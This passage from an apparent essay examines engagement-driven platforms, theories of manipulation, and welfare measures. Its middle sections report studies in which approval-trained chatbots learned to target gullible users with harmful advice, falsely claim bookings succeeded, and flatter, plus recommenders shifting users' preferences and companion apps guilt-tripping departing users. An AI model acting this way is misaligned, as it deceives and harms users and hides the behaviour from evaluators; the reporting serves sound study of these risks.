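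The $24 is hard to interpret. Some students may have offered to pay because they disapprove of TikTok, like the donor who gave £50 out of commitment, and not because a shutdown would benefit them. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with smartphone maps and found that users placed a large positive value on the maps' existence. This rules out a simple fault in the questions and makes a general dislike of technology companies an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out moral disapproval of TikTok, because few people have moral objections to maps. The answers about missing out are better evidence that many students wanted the shutdown for their own benefit.

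In a follow-up study, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people's valuations of other social apps rose more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when they alone gave it up. A regulator deciding which apps compete with TikTok could therefore reach the wrong answer by studying people who leave one at a time.

People can escape a trap of this kind by making an agreement with each other, but not by setting themselves time limits. Allcott and colleagues describe an American pledge called Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

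### What Twitter's ranking added

Experiments on how long people use an app don't show whether it gives them the posts they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking does this, using 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

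Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however the feed is ranked. The engagement-ranked and chronological tweets both reflect whom the user follows, so comparing them removes this effect. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
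| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also picked political tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. But the ranking made readers slightly happier as well as angrier.

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they appear in chronological order, which would usually be taken to mean that people prefer the engagement ranking. When Milli and colleagues asked, users did like the tweets it chose slightly more overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

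To test whether users wanted angrier tweets than their chronological feed supplied, the researchers built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking, so the ranking's extra anger was not simply what users wanted on reflection.

Ranking by stated preference reduced partisanship and hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those they reported after reading the engagement feed. A ranking based on what people say they want could therefore leave them hearing mostly from people who agree with them. Milli and colleagues found that they could greatly reduce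 hostility without this side effect by favouring less hostile tweets when a user had rated several equally. That looks like an improvement, but the preference for civility came from the researchers, not the users' ratings.

The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could search millions, and might find polite tweets from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study recorded what they saw at one moment, so it can't show how the ranking affects them over months.

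In a later and longer experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms changed how warmly they felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

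In a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Both experiments mainly measured political attitudes, so they are better evidence that feeds can change their users than that feeds harm them. But Gauthier's result is evidence against treating the accounts people follow as their own independent choices, and therefore against using a chronological feed of posts from those accounts as a neutral baseline.

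### Regulators and courts

European regulators now treat some signs of engagement as possible signs of harm. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take effective measures against them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also found TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss, which fits the reasons Allcott and colleagues give for making people wait before extending a limit.

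After issuing further preliminary findings in July about the protection of minors, the Commission turned to the ranking itself. Its November announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, described how the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to users who show interest in them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and focused on ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. A law it proposed in September would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement alone. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that relying on stated preferences could reduce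 angry content in feeds but can also create other problems.

None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence. It had not responded when Martin's article appeared. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

In the United States, the main test so far has been a lawsuit by a young woman known as K.G.M., who blamed a childhood addiction to social media for worsening her mental health problems. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in damages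 and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

Allcott and colleagues at one point describe the verdict as holding the companies liable for "deliberately designing addictive social media platforms", but negligence doesn't require intent. Punitive damages require more than carelessness. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, though malice can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety. But the verdict concerns harm to one person, and the jury did not have to decide whether the platforms make their users worse off on average.

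Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had also found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. It set a $375 million penalty, which Meta said it would also contest.

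Courts hearing such cases need a way to tell an addictive feature from one that people enjoy, since both increase the time people spend on an app. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what users would choose in advance. If people would turn autoplay off for next week but keep watching when it is on, autoplay exploits a self-control problem. If they would leave it on, it is probably a good feature. Researchers could run this test on individual features, but it would miss a product market trap, in which people would choose in advance to keep the app because their friends have it.

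Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but the next ones in Los Angeles have ended without a verdict. In July, a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before the trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Another trial reached jury selection in October before Meta settled (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). A few days later, Law360 reported in *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* that Snap had settled with both plaintiffs.

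## Manipulation that passes for satisfaction

The TikTok investigation and the lawsuits over addictive design both rely on signs that people use an app more than they want to. A system that changed what people want would leave fewer such signs, because its users would get what they now preferred and would say so if asked. Whether it had served or manipulated them would depend on how it changed their preferences, and philosophers don't agree on what makes an influence manipulative.

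### Three accounts and a notification

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. A mugger's victim can reason well and still be coerced into handing over the wallet. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead distinguishes the three by awareness and consent. Influence is persuasion if people know about it and accept it, coercion if they know about it and don't accept it, and manipulation if they are to some degree unaware of it. This definition of coercion is too broad, because it includes a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone, which the parent knows about and hasn't agreed to.

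The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also raises a case that is difficult for all three, in which an algorithm arrives at manipulative-looking tactics nobody asked for. Suppose an app's software writes thousands of notifications, sends them out at random, and keeps the ones that bring the most people back. After a few months it is sending lonely users "Your friends are wondering where you are" at eleven at night, though no employee chose the wording, the hour or the recipients.

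Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like hypnosis or subliminal advertising. The notification is neither, since the user reads it and decides whether to open the app. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's influential account is looser. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that people couldn't easily become aware of. The notification probably qualifies, because users can see the message but not why it came to them at eleven. But nagging and guilt trips don't qualify, since nobody could miss them. An account that covered every non-rational influence would include them, but it would also include photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview.

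On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. The notification that a friend is wondering about the user looks like a trick if no friend is doing so. However, Robert Noggle's 1996 version requires the manipulator to see the state of mind as faulty, which this software does not do. Other versions require only that the state of mind is faulty, so they cover the notification when its message is false. If a friend did ask after the user, the user has no false belief, although the message affects a lonely user in the same way.

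The pressure account fits the notification better. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it penalizes refusal without going as far as coercion, and here the penalty is guilt. The account also covers nagging and sulking, but not lies, and most of its proponents offer it as a description of only one kind of manipulation.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the accounts, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Playing on a weakness is different from profiting from one. A baker with cakes in the window profits from the sweet tooth of people walking past. A salesman who learns that a widow can't bear to be alone, and stays for tea until she signs, has chosen both her and his method because of her weakness. Neither changes what anyone wants. The notification is closer to the salesman's tactic, since the software picks the users on whom the message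 works, but nobody supposes that those users are weak.

Michael Klenk, who criticises the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. Software that selects messages purely by how many people return fits this definition, and so does a company that runs such software without checking what it has selected. The definition probably also covers much ordinary advertising, which some will see as a fault. It is still the most useful of these accounts for automated systems, because it can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

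A company can't justify every kind of influence by replying that some influence is unavoidable because every feed has to put something at the top. The encyclopedia answers the same defence of nudges with an example. Passengers on a packed underground train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out through the closing doors.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

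Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might include, and ask how researchers could measure each in an AI system. They don't settle on a definition themselves.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. Researchers can identify this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path leads from the system's action to its score through the user's state of mind. For example, a notification might make a user feel guilty enough to return, which raises the score. A system may still never learn to act on the incentive if it has too little data or training. It can also learn to manipulate people without the incentive, for example by imitating the novels and arguments in its training text.

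Intent, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues use the word, doesn't require a mind. A system intends an influence if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective, rather than producing it by accident. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour adapts. If engineers stopped counting visits that follow a guilt-inducing message, and the retrained software then dropped the message, that would be evidence that the software had sent it because of the visits. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that finding intent in a system does not excuse its designers.

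Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests. The system's engineers may not know how it is trying to change people either.

Harm is the most difficult part of a definition of manipulation to apply. On one recent definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply that, researchers need a baseline and a measure of how well off the person is. If they use the person's current preferences as the measure, a successful change in those preferences will count as a benefit. So a definition of manipulation that includes harm can't serve as a check on a preference-based measure of welfare unless researchers also have another measure. Leaving harm out can make the definition too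 broad. Some researchers would count all intentional influence on people as manipulation, which would include a maths tutor that orders its exercises to make pupils more confident, even if the pupils had asked for exactly that.

### Why satisfied preferences can't reveal the change

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues on changing preferences begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it constantly encourages her, so it soothes them. Alice goes back to fast food and is sincerely content.

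Write $u_\theta(x)$ for how highly someone with preferences $\theta$ rates an outcome $x$. If Alice's preferences end up as $\theta_1$, a measure based on her satisfaction records

$$M = u_{\theta_1}(x).$$

The assistant can raise $M$ by improving $x$ or by changing $\theta_1$, and we can't tell which it did from $M$ alone. Here are three possible assistants, with invented ratings out of 10.

| What the assistant does | What Alice wants afterwards | Her rating |
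|---|---|---|
| Keeps encouraging healthy meals | Healthy food, though she finds it hard | 6 |
| Soothes her, whatever the state of her health | Fast food | 9 |
| Shows her that she misread a test result and is well | Fast food | 9 |

The measure doesn't distinguish the second assistant from the third. Worse, it ranks the second above the first, so a developer who trained for high ratings would get the soothing assistant whenever soothing was easier than helping.

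This argument is strongest when the new preference lasts and is satisfied. Cruder manipulation is easier to detect. If an assistant falsely tells a traveller that it has booked a flight, the traveller may give it a high rating that evening but will find out at the airport. Philosophers would also say that the traveller's preference was never satisfied, since the traveller wanted a ticket and didn't get one. Such deception can therefore raise the ratings that developers collect without satisfying preferences in the strict sense.

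One reply is to judge the outcome by the preferences Alice started with. This standard rules out the soothing assistant, but it also rules out the third one, which helped her by correcting her mistake. It can also lock in bad starting points, as it did when Bob began as a conspiracy theorist. And when a system exploits a weakness people already have, it may be exploiting those earlier preferences.

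Another reply is to tell people how the system influenced them and ask whether they still approve. Disclosure should work well against tricks, which depend on ignorance. A lonely user who learns that no friend had asked no longer has a reason to open the app. Disclosure works less well against acquired tastes, because Alice may learn how the system shaped hers and say that she is glad. Someone must also know what to disclose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, describes an interface meant to expose the tactics during a conversation. The researchers judge it by how far users' beliefs shift. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest also asking people beforehand, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, but note that platforms have a conflict of interest in honouring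 the answers.

The third reply is to ignore the final preference and examine the process that produced it. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which suggests an experiment. We could give Alice's assistant a worse test result and see whether it still soothes her. If it says the same thing whatever the result, its reassurance is no evidence about her health. The experiment doesn't require us to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice is right. This reply seems the best of the three, though it needs access to the system and is easier to apply to blood tests than to politics, where people disagree about which reasons count. It also limits the original argument's conclusion, because evidence from outside a person's preferences can sometimes expose a successful manipulation that their satisfied preferences can't.

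### Recommenders that shift their users

Researchers first looked for this kind of influence in simulated feeds. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh built a news recommender that learned by trial and error to get clicks from simulated readers, whose political tastes shifted with what they saw. It learned to polarise readers early on, because it could then reliably please them with partisan stories. They called this user tampering. In a 2022 study, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would push simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They reduced the effect by penalising the recommender for moving users' preferences away from where they would have drifted anyway.

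These simulations show that a system will exploit changeable users if it can. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed, so the results don't show how changeable real users are.

To establish tampering on a real platform, researchers would need to show that the ranking changes users, that the change makes them more engaged later, and that the system selects posts because they have this effect. There is decent evidence for the first condition. The seven-week experiment on X, for example, found that switching to the algorithmic feed changed some political attitudes. But the effects can be tiny. When Facebook altered the emotional tone of about 689,000 people's feeds for an experiment it published in 2014, the share of emotional words in their own posts changed by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

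There is much less evidence for the other two links. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that ranking systems had learned to exploit users' reactions from one post to the next. But part of the explanation could be that people like to write and share such posts. If a system slowly reshaped users' tastes, that would be harder to spot, and outsiders rarely have the access to check. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code, it left out the model weights, which an auditor would need most. So the field data are consistent with user tampering but don't establish it.

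### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbots are easier to test, because researchers can train one themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on users' approval can do. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3. In each round, the model answered simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved kinds of answer more likely.

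They set up four kinds of conversation, and the model learned something bad in each:

- Users told it, as a therapist, about a temptation such as drug use, and it learned to encourage them.
- Users asked it to book tickets, and when the booking tool failed it learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and it learned to leave out the risks.
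- Users asked about politics, and it learned to agree with even extreme views.

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when they were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 20 of these conversations at random would have only a 33% chance of seeing a susceptible user.

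The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, and there was no difference when 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, left most of the harmful encouragement in place. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the resulting model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead used a subtler tactic, steering people away from booking.

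The clearest evidence of manipulation came from examining how the model chose its answers. The researchers gave it the same message twice, changing only the description of the user's character from independent to gullible. It gave appropriate advice to the independent user and harmful advice to the gullible one, so its answer depended on who would approve of it. When allowed to write out its reasoning first, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

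The experiments used simulated users instead of real people, and some of the set-up was artificial. In the conversations about trying something harmful, for example, users who went ahead always had a good experience. But the main result requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is a modest assumption. Separately, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on people's judgements can make a chatbot better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

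A milder version soon reached the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it because the model had become so flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

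### Approval and outcomes in controlled trials

Since then, several trials have separately measured how much people like a chatbot and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, of roughly GPT-4o's generation, on requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than human advisers did. When a Reddit forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

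The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose behaviour was endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make changes. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it affected their judgement just as much. This suggests that labelling advice as AI-generated may not protect people from its influence.

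It is less clear how much of this is harmful. Some of the 800 may have been in the right, and it does people no good to apologise when they have done nothing wrong. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which laid out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In the longest study, 1,364 Americans were divided into groups that used the flattering chatbot, the neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better after conversations and found them more helpful than users of the neutral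 one did. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and the study found no clear effect on how well they felt other people understood them or on their intellectual humility. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less.

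Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often credited it with objective advice. A developer who counted choices would ship the flattering version. Those counts would not reveal the loss of 0.19 points in social satisfaction, though that loss is small and comes from an exploratory measure.

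In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied friendliness instead of agreement. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to use humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures to seek a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

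| Outcome | Effect of seeking a relationship |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found it | +7.4 |
| How likeable | +5.4 |
| How helpful | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (no clear effect) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (no clear effect) |

The warmer versions also lost some of their appeal, going from 11 points more engaging in the first conversation to only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly train on, therefore overstate how much people will like such a model later. Meanwhile, users' sadness at parting grew. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one,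 one more develops this pattern.

The result for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. So the trial shows that friendly chatbots increase demand for themselves without a measurable benefit to health, though it doesn't show that they damage the average user's health. An economist who took that demand as evidence of better health would be wrong. Some users may still have got company or amusement that the health scales don't capture.

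Other trials of ordinary companionship also found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot made no significant difference, but people who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more.

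Averages like these may miss particular tactics. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a test of six companion apps in which a language model posed as a user, said goodbye after a short chat, and recorded the reply. It did this 200 times per app. More than a third of the replies used a tactic such as implying that leaving would hurt the companion or ignoring the goodbye. In follow-up experiments with people, these tactics led to up to 14 times more messages after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, rather than enjoyment, so engagement data would misclassify the angry replies as interest.

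### The European ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause such harm.

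The word "purposefully" seems to exempt the late-night notification, which nobody intended. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, proposed reading the word as Carroll, Chan and colleagues understand intent, so that it covers systematic behaviour by the system but not accidents. The final Act applies to techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and according to its preamble, the company need not have intended harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also mention systems that learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback. The Act could therefore plausibly cover the models that Williams and colleagues trained, although courts have yet to test this reading.

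The other conditions may be harder to meet. A regulator has to show that someone made a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but the alternative might have been no notification, a random one or a rival app's. Flattery often hides nothing, so a person who enjoys it may still have all the relevant facts. Harm must also be significant. The preamble allows regulators to add up small harms over time, but the trials so far have found average effects that are small or indistinguishable from zero. A regulator might do better with evidence about the few people whom a system treats differently. The second ban seems designed to protect such people, but the preamble's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Williams and colleagues' model singled out users who were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot, and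 neither trait is among those examples.

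## Other measures of benefit and their weaknesses

To show that a system harmed people by changing what they want, a regulator needs a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on what those people want now. Candidates include how people feel, what they say they want, and what they are able to do. Some AI researchers would instead judge a system by whether it behaves as a good assistant should.

### Adding up how people feel

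Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, think economists were too quick to give up measuring pleasure and pain on the grounds that nobody could observe them. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. For example, a man with severe amnesia might own two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

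People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In one trial of an experiment, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same for 60 seconds, then kept the hand in for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but usually less. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

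This seems to happen because people remember an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Most participants clearly felt the pain ease, and their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 14, fell from 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 after 90. If the worst moment was also 8.5, the average of the worst moment and the end is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. The same pattern appeared among patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the average of the worst and last moments, but only 0.03 with how long the procedure lasted.

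Kahneman and colleagues propose to add up the moments instead. Let $u(t)$ be how the person feels at time $t$, with zero for neither good nor bad. They make three assumptions: adding a neutral period changes nothing, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole. Given a technical condition, these hold exactly when one can rank experiences by

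$$\int_0^T v\big(u(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives zero to a neutral moment. This total avoids errors of memory and forecasting. It also removes present bias, because an hour of pain counts the same whenever it comes.

If benefit is measured by totalling how each moment feels, the order of events doesn't matter. A life that starts in misery and ends in joy scores the same as one that goes from joy to misery, provided the moments feel the same. Many people would disagree, and not necessarily because they misjudge how either life feels. Kahneman and colleagues offer the total for cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard, and they don't claim that feelings are all that matters.

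A later colonoscopy trial with 682 patients shows why the total alone can't settle even a medical question. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, so it lowered the total, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped this would make patients more willing to return for any further examination they needed. If it did, the extra minute could easily be worth the discomfort.

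### Happiness adapts too

Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give another reason to distrust choices, because they show that people make systematic errors in predicting how they will feel. People underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

Adaptation is also a problem for experienced utility. Suppose someone loses their hearing, and two years later their average mood is only slightly lower than before. An official who adds up moods will record a small loss, although the person may still badly want to hear again. The problem is the same as with Elster's fox and Sen's widows, except that feelings have adapted instead of preferences. Anyone who thinks only mood matters has to say the person is wrong to want their hearing back so badly. The alternative is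 that hearing matters to them for more than its effect on their mood.

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence on what people care about besides happiness. The researchers asked 2,699 people in the United States about imaginary choices, such as one between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. In other versions, the second question was about life satisfaction. Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time.

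When they disagreed, they mostly disagreed in the same direction:

| Choice and respondents | Expected more happiness from the first option but chose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, patients in a Denver waiting room | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national sample | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career, Cornell students | 35% | 3% |

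Only 7% of the students said that any of these mismatches in their own answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. With expected happiness held fixed, their choices still depended on sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, explaining 38% of the variation in choices by itself. Adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. The gap was wider for career decisions than for choosing between an apple and an orange.

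These were hypothetical choices, so the same team then studied real ones. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital posts where they would train. The trade-offs in these rankings differed substantially from those in the students' forecasts of their own well-being. Measures of life satisfaction came closer to the choices than momentary happiness did, even when the researchers added up the happiness over time.

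Researchers measured feelings because choices can be wrong, so agreement with choices doesn't show that life satisfaction is the better measure of benefit. Kahneman's side could read the same results as evidence that medical students choose badly. Kahneman himself, though, eventually "gave up on happiness", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

### Asking people what they want

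Researchers can use surveys to ask about things that nobody can choose alone, such as a world without TikTok, and people can answer when they aren't tempted. The main weakness is that people have nothing at stake when they answer, so they may say what sounds respectable, or what they would want if they were more disciplined.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compared what people say they want from a chatbot with what they reward when they score its answers. It used existing data on 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each person then held several conversations and scored each answer. The conversations usually began with up to four models answering the same request. The data included 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

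Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued. They measured each quality by a feature of the text. For factual answers, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. Giving a quality a higher priority had almost no effect on how much people rewarded the matching feature (0.09 points on average, too small to distinguish from zero). Length had the largest effect of any feature they measured, though the survey had never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100.

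That could mean people don't know what they want, but bad measurement is at least as likely. Readers found answers with more numbers and names barely more factual, so Chen and colleagues instead measured how factual other participants had found the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, people who put factuality first did give higher scores to the models that others found factual, and the average effect across the seven qualities was 0.93 points. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores.

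The study is discouraging for learning a separate utility function for each user. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person rewarded each feature, separately from each half of their conversations. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021, compared with 1 for perfectly reproducible estimates. A statistical model of the whole sample did find stable differences between people, especially over length, so they weren't answering at random. But the typical participant had held only six conversations, and simulations with differences of the estimated size produced correlations just as low.

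Knowing more about the individual also barely improved predictions. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding the best personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. The data come from short sessions with late-2023 models, and a company with years of a user's conversations might do better. But neither the priorities nor the scores measure benefit, so a gap between them doesn't show which is the better guide to it.

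### What people would like to prefer

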